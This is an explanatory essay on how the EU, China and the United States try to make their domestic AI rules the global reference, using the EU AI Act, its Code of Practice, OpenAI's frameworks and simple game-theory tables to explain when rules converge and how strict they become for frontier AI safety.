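# How states use domestic AI laws to shape international rules, and what this does to frontier AI safety

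## How can one country's AI law affect the rest of the world?

AI laws bind people and companies where the government that made them has authority, but some also change behaviour far outside it. A company that sells one product everywhere may follow a foreign law at home too. Legislators in other countries may copy the law's wording, and engineers may write it into an international technical standard. Several governments, above all the European Union, China and the United States, want their domestic AI rules to become the reference for everyone else. Norm competition is this rivalry over whose rules, concepts and institutions the rest of the world adopts. It matters most for the strongest AI models, because a few companies build them and sell them worldwide.

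OpenAI, the US company behind ChatGPT, offers a small example of how a foreign rule takes effect. Its Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous abilities it tests its models for and what it does when it finds them. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the framework. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said the company would address persuasion by other means, such as limiting political campaigning with its tools and investigating misuse. It would also stop specifically testing models for persuasive ability, although recent ones had already reached "medium" risk on its own scale, as Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported. No law prevented the change, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher quoted in Fortune (2025), criticised one part of the update but granted that the work "wasn't strictly required".

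Three months later the EU published its Code of Practice, a voluntary document through which developers can show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* (a copy is hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk) requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; cyber-attacks; and "harmful manipulation", roughly the use of AI to distort what large populations or important decision-makers believe and do. OpenAI signed the Code. On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and named the Code and a Californian law among the legal requirements behind it. The framework covers harmful manipulation and defines it with the Code's phrase, in American spelling, as "the strategic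 distortion of human behavior".

The European Code brought manipulation back into a new OpenAI document after the company had dropped it from its old one, but it is much less clear that the Code brought back testing for it. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release deals with influence operations better than testing beforehand. It publishes three capability tiers for each of the other risks and none for manipulation, while the Code requires measurable tiers for all four. This does not prove a breach, because the public document is only a summary and the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises such models, receives the full version. The signatories were still working out how to assess manipulation in March 2026, when they discussed it at a meeting described in CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting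 and harmful manipulation*.

### Which rules bind

The word "norm" covers all of these rules and more. A norm is a shared expectation about proper conduct, and it can work through reputation, without enforcement. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish safety policies for their strongest models, and four more joined later. More than a year and a half after the summit, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted twelve published policies, although nobody could fine a company for having none (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025).

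A statute is a law that a legislature passes and that regulators and courts enforce. The EU's AI Act is effectively a statute, although the EU calls it a "regulation", and it applies directly in every member state. A ministry or agency issues an administrative measure under powers that existing legislation gives it. The measure binds companies as a statute does, but officials can write and revise it without going back to the legislature. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, used this form for its 2023 rules on generative AI.

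A voluntary code binds only those who sign it, and often only loosely. The EU's Code is unusual because compulsory duties stand behind it. Under *Article 55* of the Act, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, developers of the most advanced models must evaluate them whether or not they sign. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signing means less paperwork and more legal certainty than proving compliance some other way. The Commission's list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and all major Chinese developers are absent from the list.

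Technical standards are specifications that experts agree on in a standards body. They are also voluntary by themselves, but EU law can give them more force. Once the EU cites a European standard in its Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard, and regulators must presume that a company following it complies with the matching part of the Act, according to Future of Life Institute's *Article 40*. The Code carries no such presumption, according to European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. No harmonised standard for general-purpose models is on the way either, because the Commission had not yet asked the standards bodies for one, so for now the Code fills the role that a standard normally would. The Commission did ask for standards for "high-risk" uses of AI in 2023, but the bodies missed two deadlines, and the first standard came out in October 2026.

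### Five routes across a border

A domestic rule can reach people elsewhere in at least five ways.

- The law can bind them directly. This is extraterritorial application: a law covers actors abroad because someone uses their product, or its output, at home. The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it has its offices, and Future of Life Institute's *Article 2* extends it to foreign AI systems whose output someone uses in the EU.
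- Companies can adopt one policy for the whole world because several would cost more. This is the "de facto" half of the Brussels effect, the spread of EU rules abroad, and it happens under conditions that the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who coined the term, has set out. OpenAI's single framework for Europe and California is a modest instance.
- Legislators can imitate. The "de jure" half of the Brussels effect consists of other states copying EU law. South Korea's AI Basic Act, for example, has a category of "high-impact" AI that resembles the EU's "high-risk" one.
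- A rule or concept can enter a technical standard that companies everywhere follow. Anthropic, a US developer, holds a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how organisations manage AI, though no legislature ever voted on it.
- Governments can carry their approach into treaties and international bodies. In July 2025, according to European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), the EU's AI Office helped run the cybersecurity tests in a joint exercise of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government testing bodies.

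These routes overlap in practice. OpenAI falls under the AI Act directly, through its Irish subsidiary, and chose to address European and Californian law in one document, which also refers to ISO 42001. Similar wording in two laws is, on its own, weak evidence of any of these routes, because both legislatures may have drawn on the same source.

Companies can also influence regulators. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, a University of Oxford study, compared the Code's third draft with documents that AI companies had already published, and found precedents from at least five companies for most of the safety measures. The study does not prove that the drafters borrowed from those companies. Still, when an American company rewrites a policy to fit the Code, some of the measures it adopts may have begun as American company policy. The chairs who led the drafting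 hope the Code will spread further, and call it "a starting point for global standards".

### The rival rule-makers

The European Union is not a country, but its 27 members share one market and one AI law, and its influence comes mainly from access to that market. The AI Act bans nine practices, including social scoring, puts heavy duties on "high-risk" uses such as software that sorts job applications, and has a separate chapter for general-purpose models. The European Commission writes in *AI Act* that the law "positions Europe to play a leading role globally". The EU has few leading AI developers of its own, so its rules for the strongest models apply mostly to foreign companies.

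China has many such developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, and regulates them mostly through administrative measures. Chinese officials and scholars speak openly of seeking "discourse power" (*huayuquan*), the ability to set the concepts, agenda and rules that others use. The government pursues it largely through diplomacy, the United Nations and standards bodies.

Most of the companies that other governments want to regulate are based in the United States. Congress has passed no general AI statute, and binding rules for the strongest models come from individual states. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Anthropic was the first major developer to publish a compliance plan, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Abroad, the federal government relies more on export policy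 and diplomacy than on a law that other countries could copy.

Beyond these three, countries such as Britain, Japan, South Korea, India and Brazil lack a market or an AI industry large enough to set the global regulatory model alone, but their choices determine how far any model spreads. Some also contribute expertise. The chairs of the EU Code remark that Britain's AI Security Institute has no regulation to enforce, but it has hired technical staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

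### Frontier models and what the law requires of their makers

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing software, answering medical questions and drafting letters. The EU AI Act's term for a frontier model is "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Under *Article 51* of the Act, a model belongs in that class if it has "high impact capabilities", which *Recital 111* defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as the most advanced models improve.

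A model's capability is hard to measure in advance, so lawmakers use training compute, the total amount of arithmetic that goes into making the model, as a stand-in. Compute is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. EU law presumes that a model has high impact capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A chip that performs a quadrillion (10^15) operations a second would take more than 300 years to do that many, and ten thousand such chips at full speed would take about twelve days. The count includes the main training run, later fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data.

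Compute only approximates capability. Better algorithms get more capability from the same amount of compute, and as computing gets cheaper, models well behind the leaders cross a fixed threshold. The Code's chairs wrote their chapter for about 5 to 15 companies and warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. The Commission can amend the threshold and can designate a model that falls below it.

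Laws and codes for frontier models draw on a fairly stable stock of frontier safety requirements, that is, duties aimed at severe harm:

- Developers publish a safety framework, a document stating which capabilities they treat as dangerous and what they will do when a model reaches them.
- They run capability evaluations, tests of whether a model could, say, help a novice make a biological weapon, and under the Code the testers must match the skill of a realistic attacker in drawing the ability out.
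- They report serious incidents to a regulator, for which the Code allows two days if a model has led to serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten if it has led to a death.
- They protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that let anyone with a copy run the model, against thieves who, in the Code's definition of an outside attacker, include teams of about ten professionals with up to €1 million to spend.
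- They have independent outsiders assess the model, though the Code waives this if the model is similar to one that has already passed or if the developer has searched and found nobody qualified.
- They protect whistleblowers, employees who take safety concerns to the authorities, a point that Anthropic counts among the main elements of the Californian law and that the Code mentions only as one sign of a healthy "risk culture".

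### Three things called convergence

People who say that AI rules are "converging" can mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Convergence of text means that laws, codes and company documents increasingly use the same words. OpenAI's definition of manipulation is one example. Another is in Google DeepMind's safety framework, where the company promises to update the framework early if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the framework's adequacy, or the company's adherence to it, "has been materially undermined" (quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). The Code's clause on updates is almost identical. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) dates this version of the framework to 22 September 2025, ten weeks after the Code.

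Company practice converges when developers do similar things, whatever their documents say. The evidence of this is more mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, describes company frameworks with much the same parts: models of possible threats, attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour and tests of dangerous capabilities. But the frameworks differ on where the danger thresholds lie, how often to test and what to do at the worst level, where one company might delete the model and another only pause its development. Companies also don't always do what they promise. The November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study that found they followed their earlier voluntary commitments most closely on marking AI-generated content and least closely on securing model weights.

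Enforcement converges when regulators inspect, demand changes and impose penalties in similar ways. Two countries could pass the same rule and enforce it in completely different ways, because enforcement depends on staff, powers and political will. The EU's duties for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, a year before the Commission could fine anyone for breaking them. The Code's chairs thought the AI Office's safety unit needed to grow to 100 people.

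A rule can therefore spread without making anyone safer. A company may adopt the rule's vocabulary without changing its tests. The shared text may describe what the leading companies already do, which could still raise the standard at companies that lag behind but would change nothing for the leaders. Or governments may agree on a duty that is too weak. The OpenAI case is hard to classify even with the documents available. If the company is right that monitoring catches influence operations better than tests before release do, its missing tiers may reduce safety very little. If it is wrong, the Code has so far changed the company's public list of risks more than its handling of influence operations.

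Common wording can still matter later, because a regulator can hold a company to it. OpenAI now commits to assessing its framework at least once every twelve months and, for the EU Code, to writing and carrying out a plan to fix any failure to follow it. Whether that commitment has any force depends on the AI Office, which is entitled to see the full framework and can compare it with what the company does.

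## When does rivalry between regulators lead to a common rule, and how strict is it?

Two governments may disagree over a rule because both want a common rule but each wants it to be its own, as can happen with the format of an incident report. They may also disagree because each wants the other to take on a burdensome duty while avoiding it itself. Abbott and Snidal make the same distinction in *International "Standards" and International Governance*. Some standards pose a coordination problem, because a standard is worth more when others use it too, while others pose a prisoners' dilemma, in which each party gains by leaving the effort to everyone else. Political scientists model both situations as simple games in which what each player gets depends on the choices of both.

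### When both sides want to match

Companies gain when two markets share a rule because they avoid "costly customization for each market" (*Aiming for AI Interoperability*, 2026) and customers have more reason to trust foreign products. Suppose two blocs must each choose between rule A, which Bloc 1 already uses, and rule B, which Bloc 2 uses. The first number in each cell is Bloc 1's payoff and the second is Bloc 2's. The numbers are illustrative.

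| | Bloc 2 chooses A | Bloc 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Bloc 1 chooses A** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Bloc 1 chooses B** | 1, 1 | 2, 3 |

Either match is stable because neither bloc gains by switching alone. If both use A, for example, Bloc 2 would drop from 2 to 1 by going back to B. But Bloc 1 would rather match on A and Bloc 2 on B, so each has a reason to move first. If Bloc 1 passes a law requiring A that it can't easily undo, Bloc 2 does best by accepting A, and Bloc 1 gets 3. If both rush to legislate their preferred rules, they get 1 each.

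The blocs run a considerable risk of mismatch even when both reason well. In the game's other equilibrium, neither knows what the other will do, and each picks its own rule two times in three. They then mismatch five times in nine and average about 1.67 each, less than a bloc gets from matching on the other's rule. If the burden of changing its law lowers a bloc's payoff by more than 1, it prefers the mismatch to switching, which is roughly why countries still have different electrical sockets.

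The political scientist Stephen Krasner studied this kind of conflict in a 1991 article on international communications. Both matches in the table lie on what economists call the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. Krasner complained that theorists of cooperation had focused on how states reach the frontier, through better information and monitoring, and neglected the fight over which point on it to choose. Bargaining power mostly decided that fight. States set up common arrangements for the radio spectrum and telecommunications, where none of them could settle matters alone, and those arrangements changed when new technology shifted power among states. In broadcasting and remote sensing (the observation of the Earth from satellites), power was lopsided and states disagreed about basic principles. No common rules emerged in those two areas,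 and the stronger states had "simply done what they pleased".

Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli came to a different answer for private standards bodies. *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (The Regulatory Review, 2011) summarises their project, for which they surveyed more than 2,000 firms and held over 200 interviews. It covered the board that writes accounting rules for companies in more than a hundred countries, and also ISO and the IEC, which together produce 85 percent of international standards for manufactured goods. Influence depended on whether a country's own standards organisations told their members early what was on the international agenda and got them to speak with one voice. American institutions did this well in finance and badly in product standards, and European ones did the reverse, so Americans tended to win on accounting and Europeans on products. Economic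 size can't easily explain this difference between the two fields.

The two findings are compatible, because Krasner studied bargaining between states and Büthe and Mattli studied bodies in which states play little part. A bloc's chances therefore depend on where the bargaining takes place, and blocs know this. Daniel Drezner, another political scientist, predicted in Cato Unbound (2007) that more great powers would lead to more "forum shopping", in which states take an issue to whichever body suits them, and to more new bodies. Drezner allowed that this could be healthy, since organisations that compete for members have reason to perform better.

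### When each side would rather the other paid

Suppose two states each choose a strict or a lax rule for their AI developers. A strict rule makes people in both states safer but slows the developers that follow it.

| | State 2 strict | State 2 lax |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 strict** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **State 1 lax** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If State 2 is strict, State 1 scores 3 by being strict and 4 by being lax. If State 2 is lax, State 1 scores 0 by being strict and 1 by being lax. State 1 does better by being lax either way, and so does State 2, so both are lax and score 1 when they could have scored 3. This is a prisoners' dilemma, and *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law paper, argues that states regulating AI are in one, with no third party to enforce cooperation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls the result the "Regulation Sacrifice": every major power professes support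 for responsible AI, but each puts off concrete limits for fear of losing its lead. The article also questions whether the sacrifice brings much national security. If it doesn't, the score of 4 for being lax while the other state is strict is too high, and the dilemma is partly a matter of perception.

Governments choose more than once, which gives them a way to avoid both ending up lax. If each state starts strict and answers any lapse by the other with permanent laxity, a state that lapses gains 1 now (4 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). It therefore does better to stay strict as long as it values each round at more than a third of the one before. This works only if each state can see what the other is doing, which is difficult because much of what a safety rule requires happens inside companies. People do seem to play this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe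 Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a race against an opponent. Their choices depended on what the opponent had done before, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. Governments have more advisers and more at stake than participants in a laboratory game, so they may choose differently.

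In an older version of the worry, the race to the bottom, governments cut standards to attract mobile firms, others follow, and all end up with less protection than they wanted. In *Regulatory Races*, Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016) surveyed research on labour, the environment, corporate governance and banking, and found fairly little support for this theory. A race requires that firms move in response to rules and that governments set rules with those moves in mind, and they rarely found both conditions together. Most of the time domestic politics produced a patchwork of rules, and where rules did converge, the cause was more often deliberate harmonisation or imitation. These findings apply less well to frontier AI, because a government that fears losing a technological lead can relax its rules for companies that never threatened to leave.

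Rivalry can also push standards up. David Vogel's book *Trading Up* named this the "California effect", after California's limits on car emissions, which other American states later adopted. Perkins and Neumayer (2010), in *Does the ‘California effect’ operate across borders*, explain how it works. A country with a large market may keep out imports that do not meet its product standards. Foreign manufacturers redesign their products to sell there, and since one design is cheaper than two, they have a reason to sell the same one at home. They may then lobby their own government for the strict standard, because it would burden local competitors that lack the technology. In the 1980s the West German government pressed for tighter car emission limits across the European Community. Public alarm about acid rain was one cause, but it helped that German carmakers already built cars for the stricter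 American market.

It is less clear how often this happens. Perkins and Neumayer found that developing countries which export more cars and parts to places with strict emission standards tend to have stricter standards themselves. They chose cars because conditions in that industry favour the effect. The earlier large studies they review had mixed results. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a ‘California effect’ in US environmental policymaking*, studied American states' total spending on pollution control between 1977 and 1994 and found at best a minor role for California. Emission limits apply to cars sold across borders, but much pollution spending concerns factories, which stay in one state. Princen (2004), in *Trading Up in the Transatlantic Relationship*, compared two disputes in which the EU limited North American imports, or threatened to, because standards there differed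 from its own. European data protection rules produced a California effect but the ban on hormone-treated beef did not, so a large market isn't enough by itself. The essays in *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, which followed up Vogel's book, report both lasting differences between countries and a general movement towards stricter standards.

The legal scholar Peter Swire distinguished a "Race to Strictness" from a "Race to Laxity" and pointed out that stricter rules aren't necessarily better. Either race can be good or bad, depending on whether the rule was worth having.

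### What market access changes

The California effect changes two payoffs in the strictness game. A lax state whose companies have to meet the strict state's rule anyway loses part of its advantage, so its payoff falls from 4 to 4 − *m*. A state that is strict alone gets some protection from foreign companies too, because its rule binds them, so its payoff rises from 0 to *g*.

If the other state is strict, a state gets 3 from being strict and 4 − *m* from being lax, so strictness is its best reply when *m* is above 1. If the other state is lax, it gets *g* from being strict and 1 from being lax, so strictness is its best reply when *g* is above 1. The two conditions are independent, so there are four cases.

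| | *g* below 1 | *g* above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ***m* below 1** | Both lax | One strict, one lax |
| ***m* above 1** | Both strict or both lax | Both strict |

When *m* is above 1 and *g* is below 1, there are two stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what each state expects the other to do. Suppose *m* = 1.5 and *g* = 0.5. If both states are strict, each gets 3 and would get 2.5 by switching to lax rules. If both are lax, each gets 1 and would get 0.5 by becoming strict alone. A state should choose strict rules only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same, and if *g* = 0 it needs to be more than two-thirds sure. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, found much the same for climate cooperation. Linking cooperation to trade at best turns the problem into a coordination game, so trade pressure makes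 the good outcome possible but doesn't guarantee it.

The case with *m* below 1 and *g* above 1 gets less attention, though it may describe frontier AI better. With *m* = 0.5 and *g* = 1.5, the strict state's payoff would fall from 1.5 to 1 if it relaxed its rule, and the lax state's would fall from 3.5 to 3 if it tightened its own. Neither state has a reason to change, so their rules remain different.

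On these numbers, a large importer of AI can keep a strict rule alone far more easily than it can make other governments pass one. If a lax state's companies follow the foreign rule in everything they do, that state's payoff is about 3, roughly what it would get by adopting the rule itself. That puts *m* at about 1, which is the threshold. Moving *m* clearly past the threshold takes some other pressure, such as exporters who want the rule to bind their local competitors. The strict state's payoff, by contrast, can rise from 0 towards 3 as its rule reaches more foreign companies, and staying strict is worthwhile once that payoff reaches 1.

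A government can try to raise *m* on purpose. Trager and colleagues (2023) proposed an international organisation that would certify whole states, and member states would then refuse goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified ones. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) compares such trade limits to the AI Act, which keeps non-compliant systems off the EU market. However, an American model that meets the Act can enter Europe even though the United States has no such law, whereas the certification scheme would penalise the United States by shutting the model out until the country passed one. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) discusses clauses that ease market access for countries with equivalent rules, describes them as unlikely in AI regulation, and suggests that they would work mainly on countries with less geopolitical weight.

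Threats of punishment may also fail or backfire. In *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders*, Eichner and Pethig (2015) simulated a climate agreement whose members threatened to embargo countries outside it. For some parameter values, the threat held together an agreement that would otherwise have collapsed. For others, it was unnecessary, ineffective or even counterproductive, depending partly on how much the countries differed.

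### More than two players

AI rules involve at least three large powers and many smaller states. In his 2007 book on global regulation, Drezner handles cases like this by asking whether the great powers agree and what everyone else wants. He defines a great power as a jurisdiction whose market is big enough for it to make rules that others follow, and he had the United States and the EU in mind. A commentary from the Internet Governance Project (2007) sets out the theory's four possible results.

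When the two great powers agree and the rest of the world doesn't strongly object, they produce harmonised standards that work. When they agree and the rest resists, they avoid universal organisations and write "club" standards among themselves, then press others to join. Rich countries' rules against money laundering spread this way. When the great powers disagree and each has a cluster of allies, rival standards appear. When they disagree and other countries' interests are also scattered, the result is a "sham" standard, a global principle that nobody can enforce. Drezner's example is Article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression.

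China now also counts as a great power, which makes agreement among the great powers harder. The theory also implies that a worldwide declaration on AI is poor evidence of agreement, because governments that disagree have good reason to sign something harmless.

### Which safety duties belong to which game

Much of what frontier safety laws require belongs to the matching game. Whether a company reports an incident on a European or a Californian form matters little, but it saves work if the forms are the same. The same is true of the headings of a safety framework, the method for counting training compute and most definitions. Governments may still fight over these, because the side whose version is adopted has less to change, but both lose if they fail to agree.

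Delay is the clearest case of the strictness game. If a developer must finish its tests before releasing a model, a competitor may release first, while everyone, including competitors, benefits from avoiding a disaster. Independent assessment, duties to stop development at a given level of danger, and spending on security have the same structure. Security is a milder case because a company already has reason to protect its model's weights, which are its most valuable property, and a government has its own reasons to keep them from a rival state.

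*m* also varies between duties. A company can comply with a rule that requires a delay by launching later in Europe and on time everywhere else, which does its home state almost no harm. But it can't secure the model's weights for Europeans alone. Strict security rules should therefore spread further than strict rules on release dates.

Some duties involve both a coordination problem and a conflict over strictness. Two regulators who agree on how to count compute can still disagree about where to set the threshold, which determines which companies bear the compliance costs. Definitions also affect strictness, since a narrow definition of "serious incident" makes the rule that uses it more lax. When two laws share a term, governments may therefore have agreed on common language, which is easier, without agreeing on how strict the rule should be.

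### What the games leave out

The tables include companies only through their effects on *m* and *g*. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025), in *AI regulation*, treat them as players. In their model, a government regulates, and companies then comply, evade the rule by moving the activity abroad, or leave the market. The government then decides whether to tolerate evasion or extend its law across borders. Companies can also reward a country for keeping its rules light, as Ireland's low-tax, low-regulation policy towards technology firms illustrates. Withdrawal matters most for the strictness game, because if a developer keeps its best model out of a strict market, that market's *g* shrinks and so does the pressure on the developer's home state.

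Lancieri and colleagues identify four possible outcomes: local regimes that coexist comfortably, harmonisation, one power's rules spreading through companies, and fragmentation. Which one occurs depends on how far governments' preferences diverge and how much companies lose by making separate products for different markets. For AI, they expect fragmentation with occasional bursts of cooperation. In a shorter account, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold warn that companies could also bring about harmonisation by persuading governments everywhere to regulate lightly.

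*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents a second company-level model. A generalist company builds a technology to some level of safety, a specialist then adapts it and may make it safer, and a regulator sets a minimum safety level for each. In this model, a weak minimum can leave the technology less safe than no rule at all, while a well-targeted one can raise safety and benefit both companies. The labels "strict" and "lax" in the tables therefore simplify how rules affect safety.

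The games also treat each state as a single actor with fixed preferences. But Carruthers and Lamoreaux's patchwork came from politics inside jurisdictions, and AI has similar cases. Lancieri and colleagues report that technology companies invoked the innovation race when they successfully pressed California's governor to veto an AI safety bill in 2024. An official who cites the race may be more concerned with a domestic ally than with a foreign rival.

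The model's largest omission is that governments disagree about the danger. The payoff of 1 for mutual laxity assumes that both governments think unrestrained development would hurt them. A government that considers severe harm unlikely might value mutual laxity at 3.5, above mutual strictness, and would then have no reason to want a strict common rule. Conversely, a government that expected its own laxity to lower its payoff by more than 1 through harm at home would choose strictness whatever its rival did, even without trade incentives. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that the precautionary principle obliges states to act before the evidence is conclusive. Governments that accept this have different payoffs from those that don't, and new evidence about risk could do more to bring about common rules than even a well-designed treaty.

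Finally, states may care about being ahead of their rivals as well as about their own payoff. In the matching game, Bloc 2 gets 2 from accepting rule A, while Bloc 1 gets 3. If Bloc 2 minds each point it is behind more than it values a point of its own, it will refuse rule A and choose a mismatch, in which both get 1.

### Predictions

The theories disagree enough for evidence to tell some of them apart.

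1. Governments will agree on report formats, definitions and the contents of safety frameworks sooner, and in greater numbers, than on duties that delay releases. If costly duties spread just as fast, the division between the two games is wrong or governments fear the risk more than the payoffs assume.
2. Companies will follow a strict foreign rule more often than their home governments copy it. Copying should be likeliest where big exporters ask for it.
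3. A state that is strict alone will stay strict only while it can bind foreign developers. If they withhold models or its regulator can't enforce the rule, it should postpone or soften the rule.
4. Governments that believe they are behind in AI will loosen their rules before those that believe they are ahead. This follows from the race experiment, and a leader that loosens first would count against it.
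5. While the United States, the EU and China disagree about costly duties, texts that all three sign will be vague and carry no penalties, and any with real obligations will come from smaller groups. One binding agreement among the three, with inspections, would refute this.
6. If Büthe and Mattli are right, the blocs that do best in technical standards bodies will be those that organise early and speak with one voice, whatever the size of their AI industry. If Krasner's account extends to these bodies, the United States should usually get its way there, because it has most of the leading developers.

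## How do European rules reach companies outside Europe, and how far has the AI Act done so?

A strict rule puts pressure on other governments only if it reaches their companies. Anu Bradford's theory of the Brussels effect is the best-known account of when European rules reach companies abroad. Greenleaf's *EU AI Act* quotes her view that "market forces alone are often sufficient" to turn the EU's standard into the world's.

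The theory has five conditions, which *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* sets out as a list. In plain terms they are:

1. **Market size.** The market is too valuable for companies to give up.
2. **Regulatory capacity.** The regulator has the expertise to write workable rules and the power to enforce them.
3. **Strict rules.** The rule is so demanding that a company which follows it will usually satisfy other countries' laws too.
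4. **Targets that cannot move away.** A bank can shift deposits to another country, but a company that sells to Germans can't move the Germans. Nor does the rule put so many buyers off that the market stops being worth serving.
5. **Products that companies cannot split by market.** A separate version for Europe is impossible or too expensive.

The usual example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law of 2016. It protects some 450 million consumers, who don't move abroad to escape regulation. Its rules were stricter than most, and regulators can impose large fines. According to *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025), data also flows across borders, which makes European users hard to separate from the rest, so Apple and Google adopted GDPR standards for their whole market. Many websites outside Europe began to ask visitors for consent to cookies, the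 small files that track them. California and Brazil then passed privacy laws that drew on the GDPR.

Even in digital regulation, the fifth condition has not always held. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* (2026), an opinion article, notes that as American hostility to EU technology law grew, some companies changed their services only for European users. Whether a product can be split therefore depends partly on the company's motivation.

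### Bradford's conditions and AI models

AI companies clearly want the European market, since Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI would have had little reason to sign the Code of Practice if they had meant to leave. The EU's regulatory capacity is less certain. *The EU AI Act will have global impact* (Engler, Brookings, 2022) cites a Center for European Policy Studies warning that Europe could lose its advantage in digital regulation as other governments build up their own expertise. The European Commission has at least started to use its powers. In November 2026, it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

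The AI Act requires little of most AI systems beyond some disclosure, so a company that complies with the rules for those systems can't assume it has met stricter laws elsewhere. A Brussels effect should be most likely for high-risk systems and the strongest general-purpose models, where the Act's duties are heavy.

The fourth condition holds only in part. A company can't escape the Act by moving its office out of Europe, because the Act applies across borders. But a provider can sometimes avoid the heavier duties by concluding for itself that a system on the Act's high-risk list does not pose a high risk. Frontier developers have less room to do this, since a compute threshold and the Commission's decisions determine which models face the heavier duties. They can still withhold a model from Europe or release it there later.

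That possibility makes the fifth condition the hardest one for AI to meet. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 study by Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung, compares two costs for a company that has chosen to stay in Europe. The first, *s*, is the extra cost of keeping a separate European version, which is high if the company has to change something basic early in development and then maintain two sets of technology. The second, *w*, is the cost of applying the European rule everywhere else, including sales lost to competitors that ignore the rule. The company applies the rule worldwide if *s* is greater than *w*.

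The two costs differ from duty to duty, even for the same model.

| Duty | Separate treatment for Europe (*s*) | Applying it elsewhere (*w*) | Expected reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test a model for dangerous abilities | High, as the tests concern the model itself | Near zero once the tests exist | Worldwide |
| Tell website visitors that a chatbot is a machine | Low | Lower still | Worldwide |
| Have a person oversee each hiring tool | Low, as tools already differ by client | High, and it recurs | Europe only |
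| Delay release until tests are complete | Near zero | Weeks of lost revenue | Europe only |

The first and last rows together show a safety problem. A developer could release a model in the United States, test it to European standards over the following weeks, and then release it in Europe. A count of companies that follow European testing rules would include this developer, but Americans would have used the model before anyone knew the test results.

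The Center for AI Policy's *The EU AI Act and Brussels Effect* identifies launch delays caused by evaluations as the reason companies would make separate products for separate markets, but calls this "a tenuous incentive". That may be right when testing takes days, but it is less convincing when several developers release competing models within weeks of each other and customers switch to the best one.

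Some companies do release AI models later in Europe. A study covered in July by Euronews, in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026), linked slower releases of language models there to data protection rules. Those rules are the standard example of the Brussels effect, but they now also give companies a reason to treat Europe separately. *Politics is local but AI is everywhere*, an opinion piece from the FII Institute, cites a survey of more than 1,000 technology firms in which nearly 60 percent of developers in the EU and the UK reported launch delays, a third had removed features to comply, and 60 percent had received frontier models late. The survey is weak evidence about the AI Act in particular, because the firms were describing their own troubles and the Act is not law in the UK.

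### The forecasts of 2022

In August 2022, when the Act was still a proposal, Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively forecast both forms of the Brussels effect for parts of the law. They expected companies to extend the high-risk rules to some products sold abroad, especially medical devices, some worker management systems, some legal technology and some biometric systems that sort people. The duties most likely to spread were those on risk management, record-keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They expected the rules for credit scoring and government uses to spread less because those markets are more regional. High-risk systems made up an estimated 5 to 15 percent of the EU's AI market, so even a strong effect would have covered a small part of it.

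They added several reasons to Bradford's. Customers elsewhere might take European compliance as a mark of quality, which would lower *w*. Developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products, might want everything built on them to meet EU rules by default. The proposal put no special duties on such models at the time. The authors noted that legislators might add some, and legislators later did.

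They thought countries that trade heavily with the EU were the most likely to copy its legislation, and that China was more likely to do so than the United States. They also thought a "Washington effect" was unlikely because America would probably not pass stricter rules than Europe. They expected a Chinese equivalent working through companies to struggle because many firms already make separate products for China. The Chinese case does not meet the fifth condition, and it shows that large companies can split products by market when a government's demands are unusual enough.

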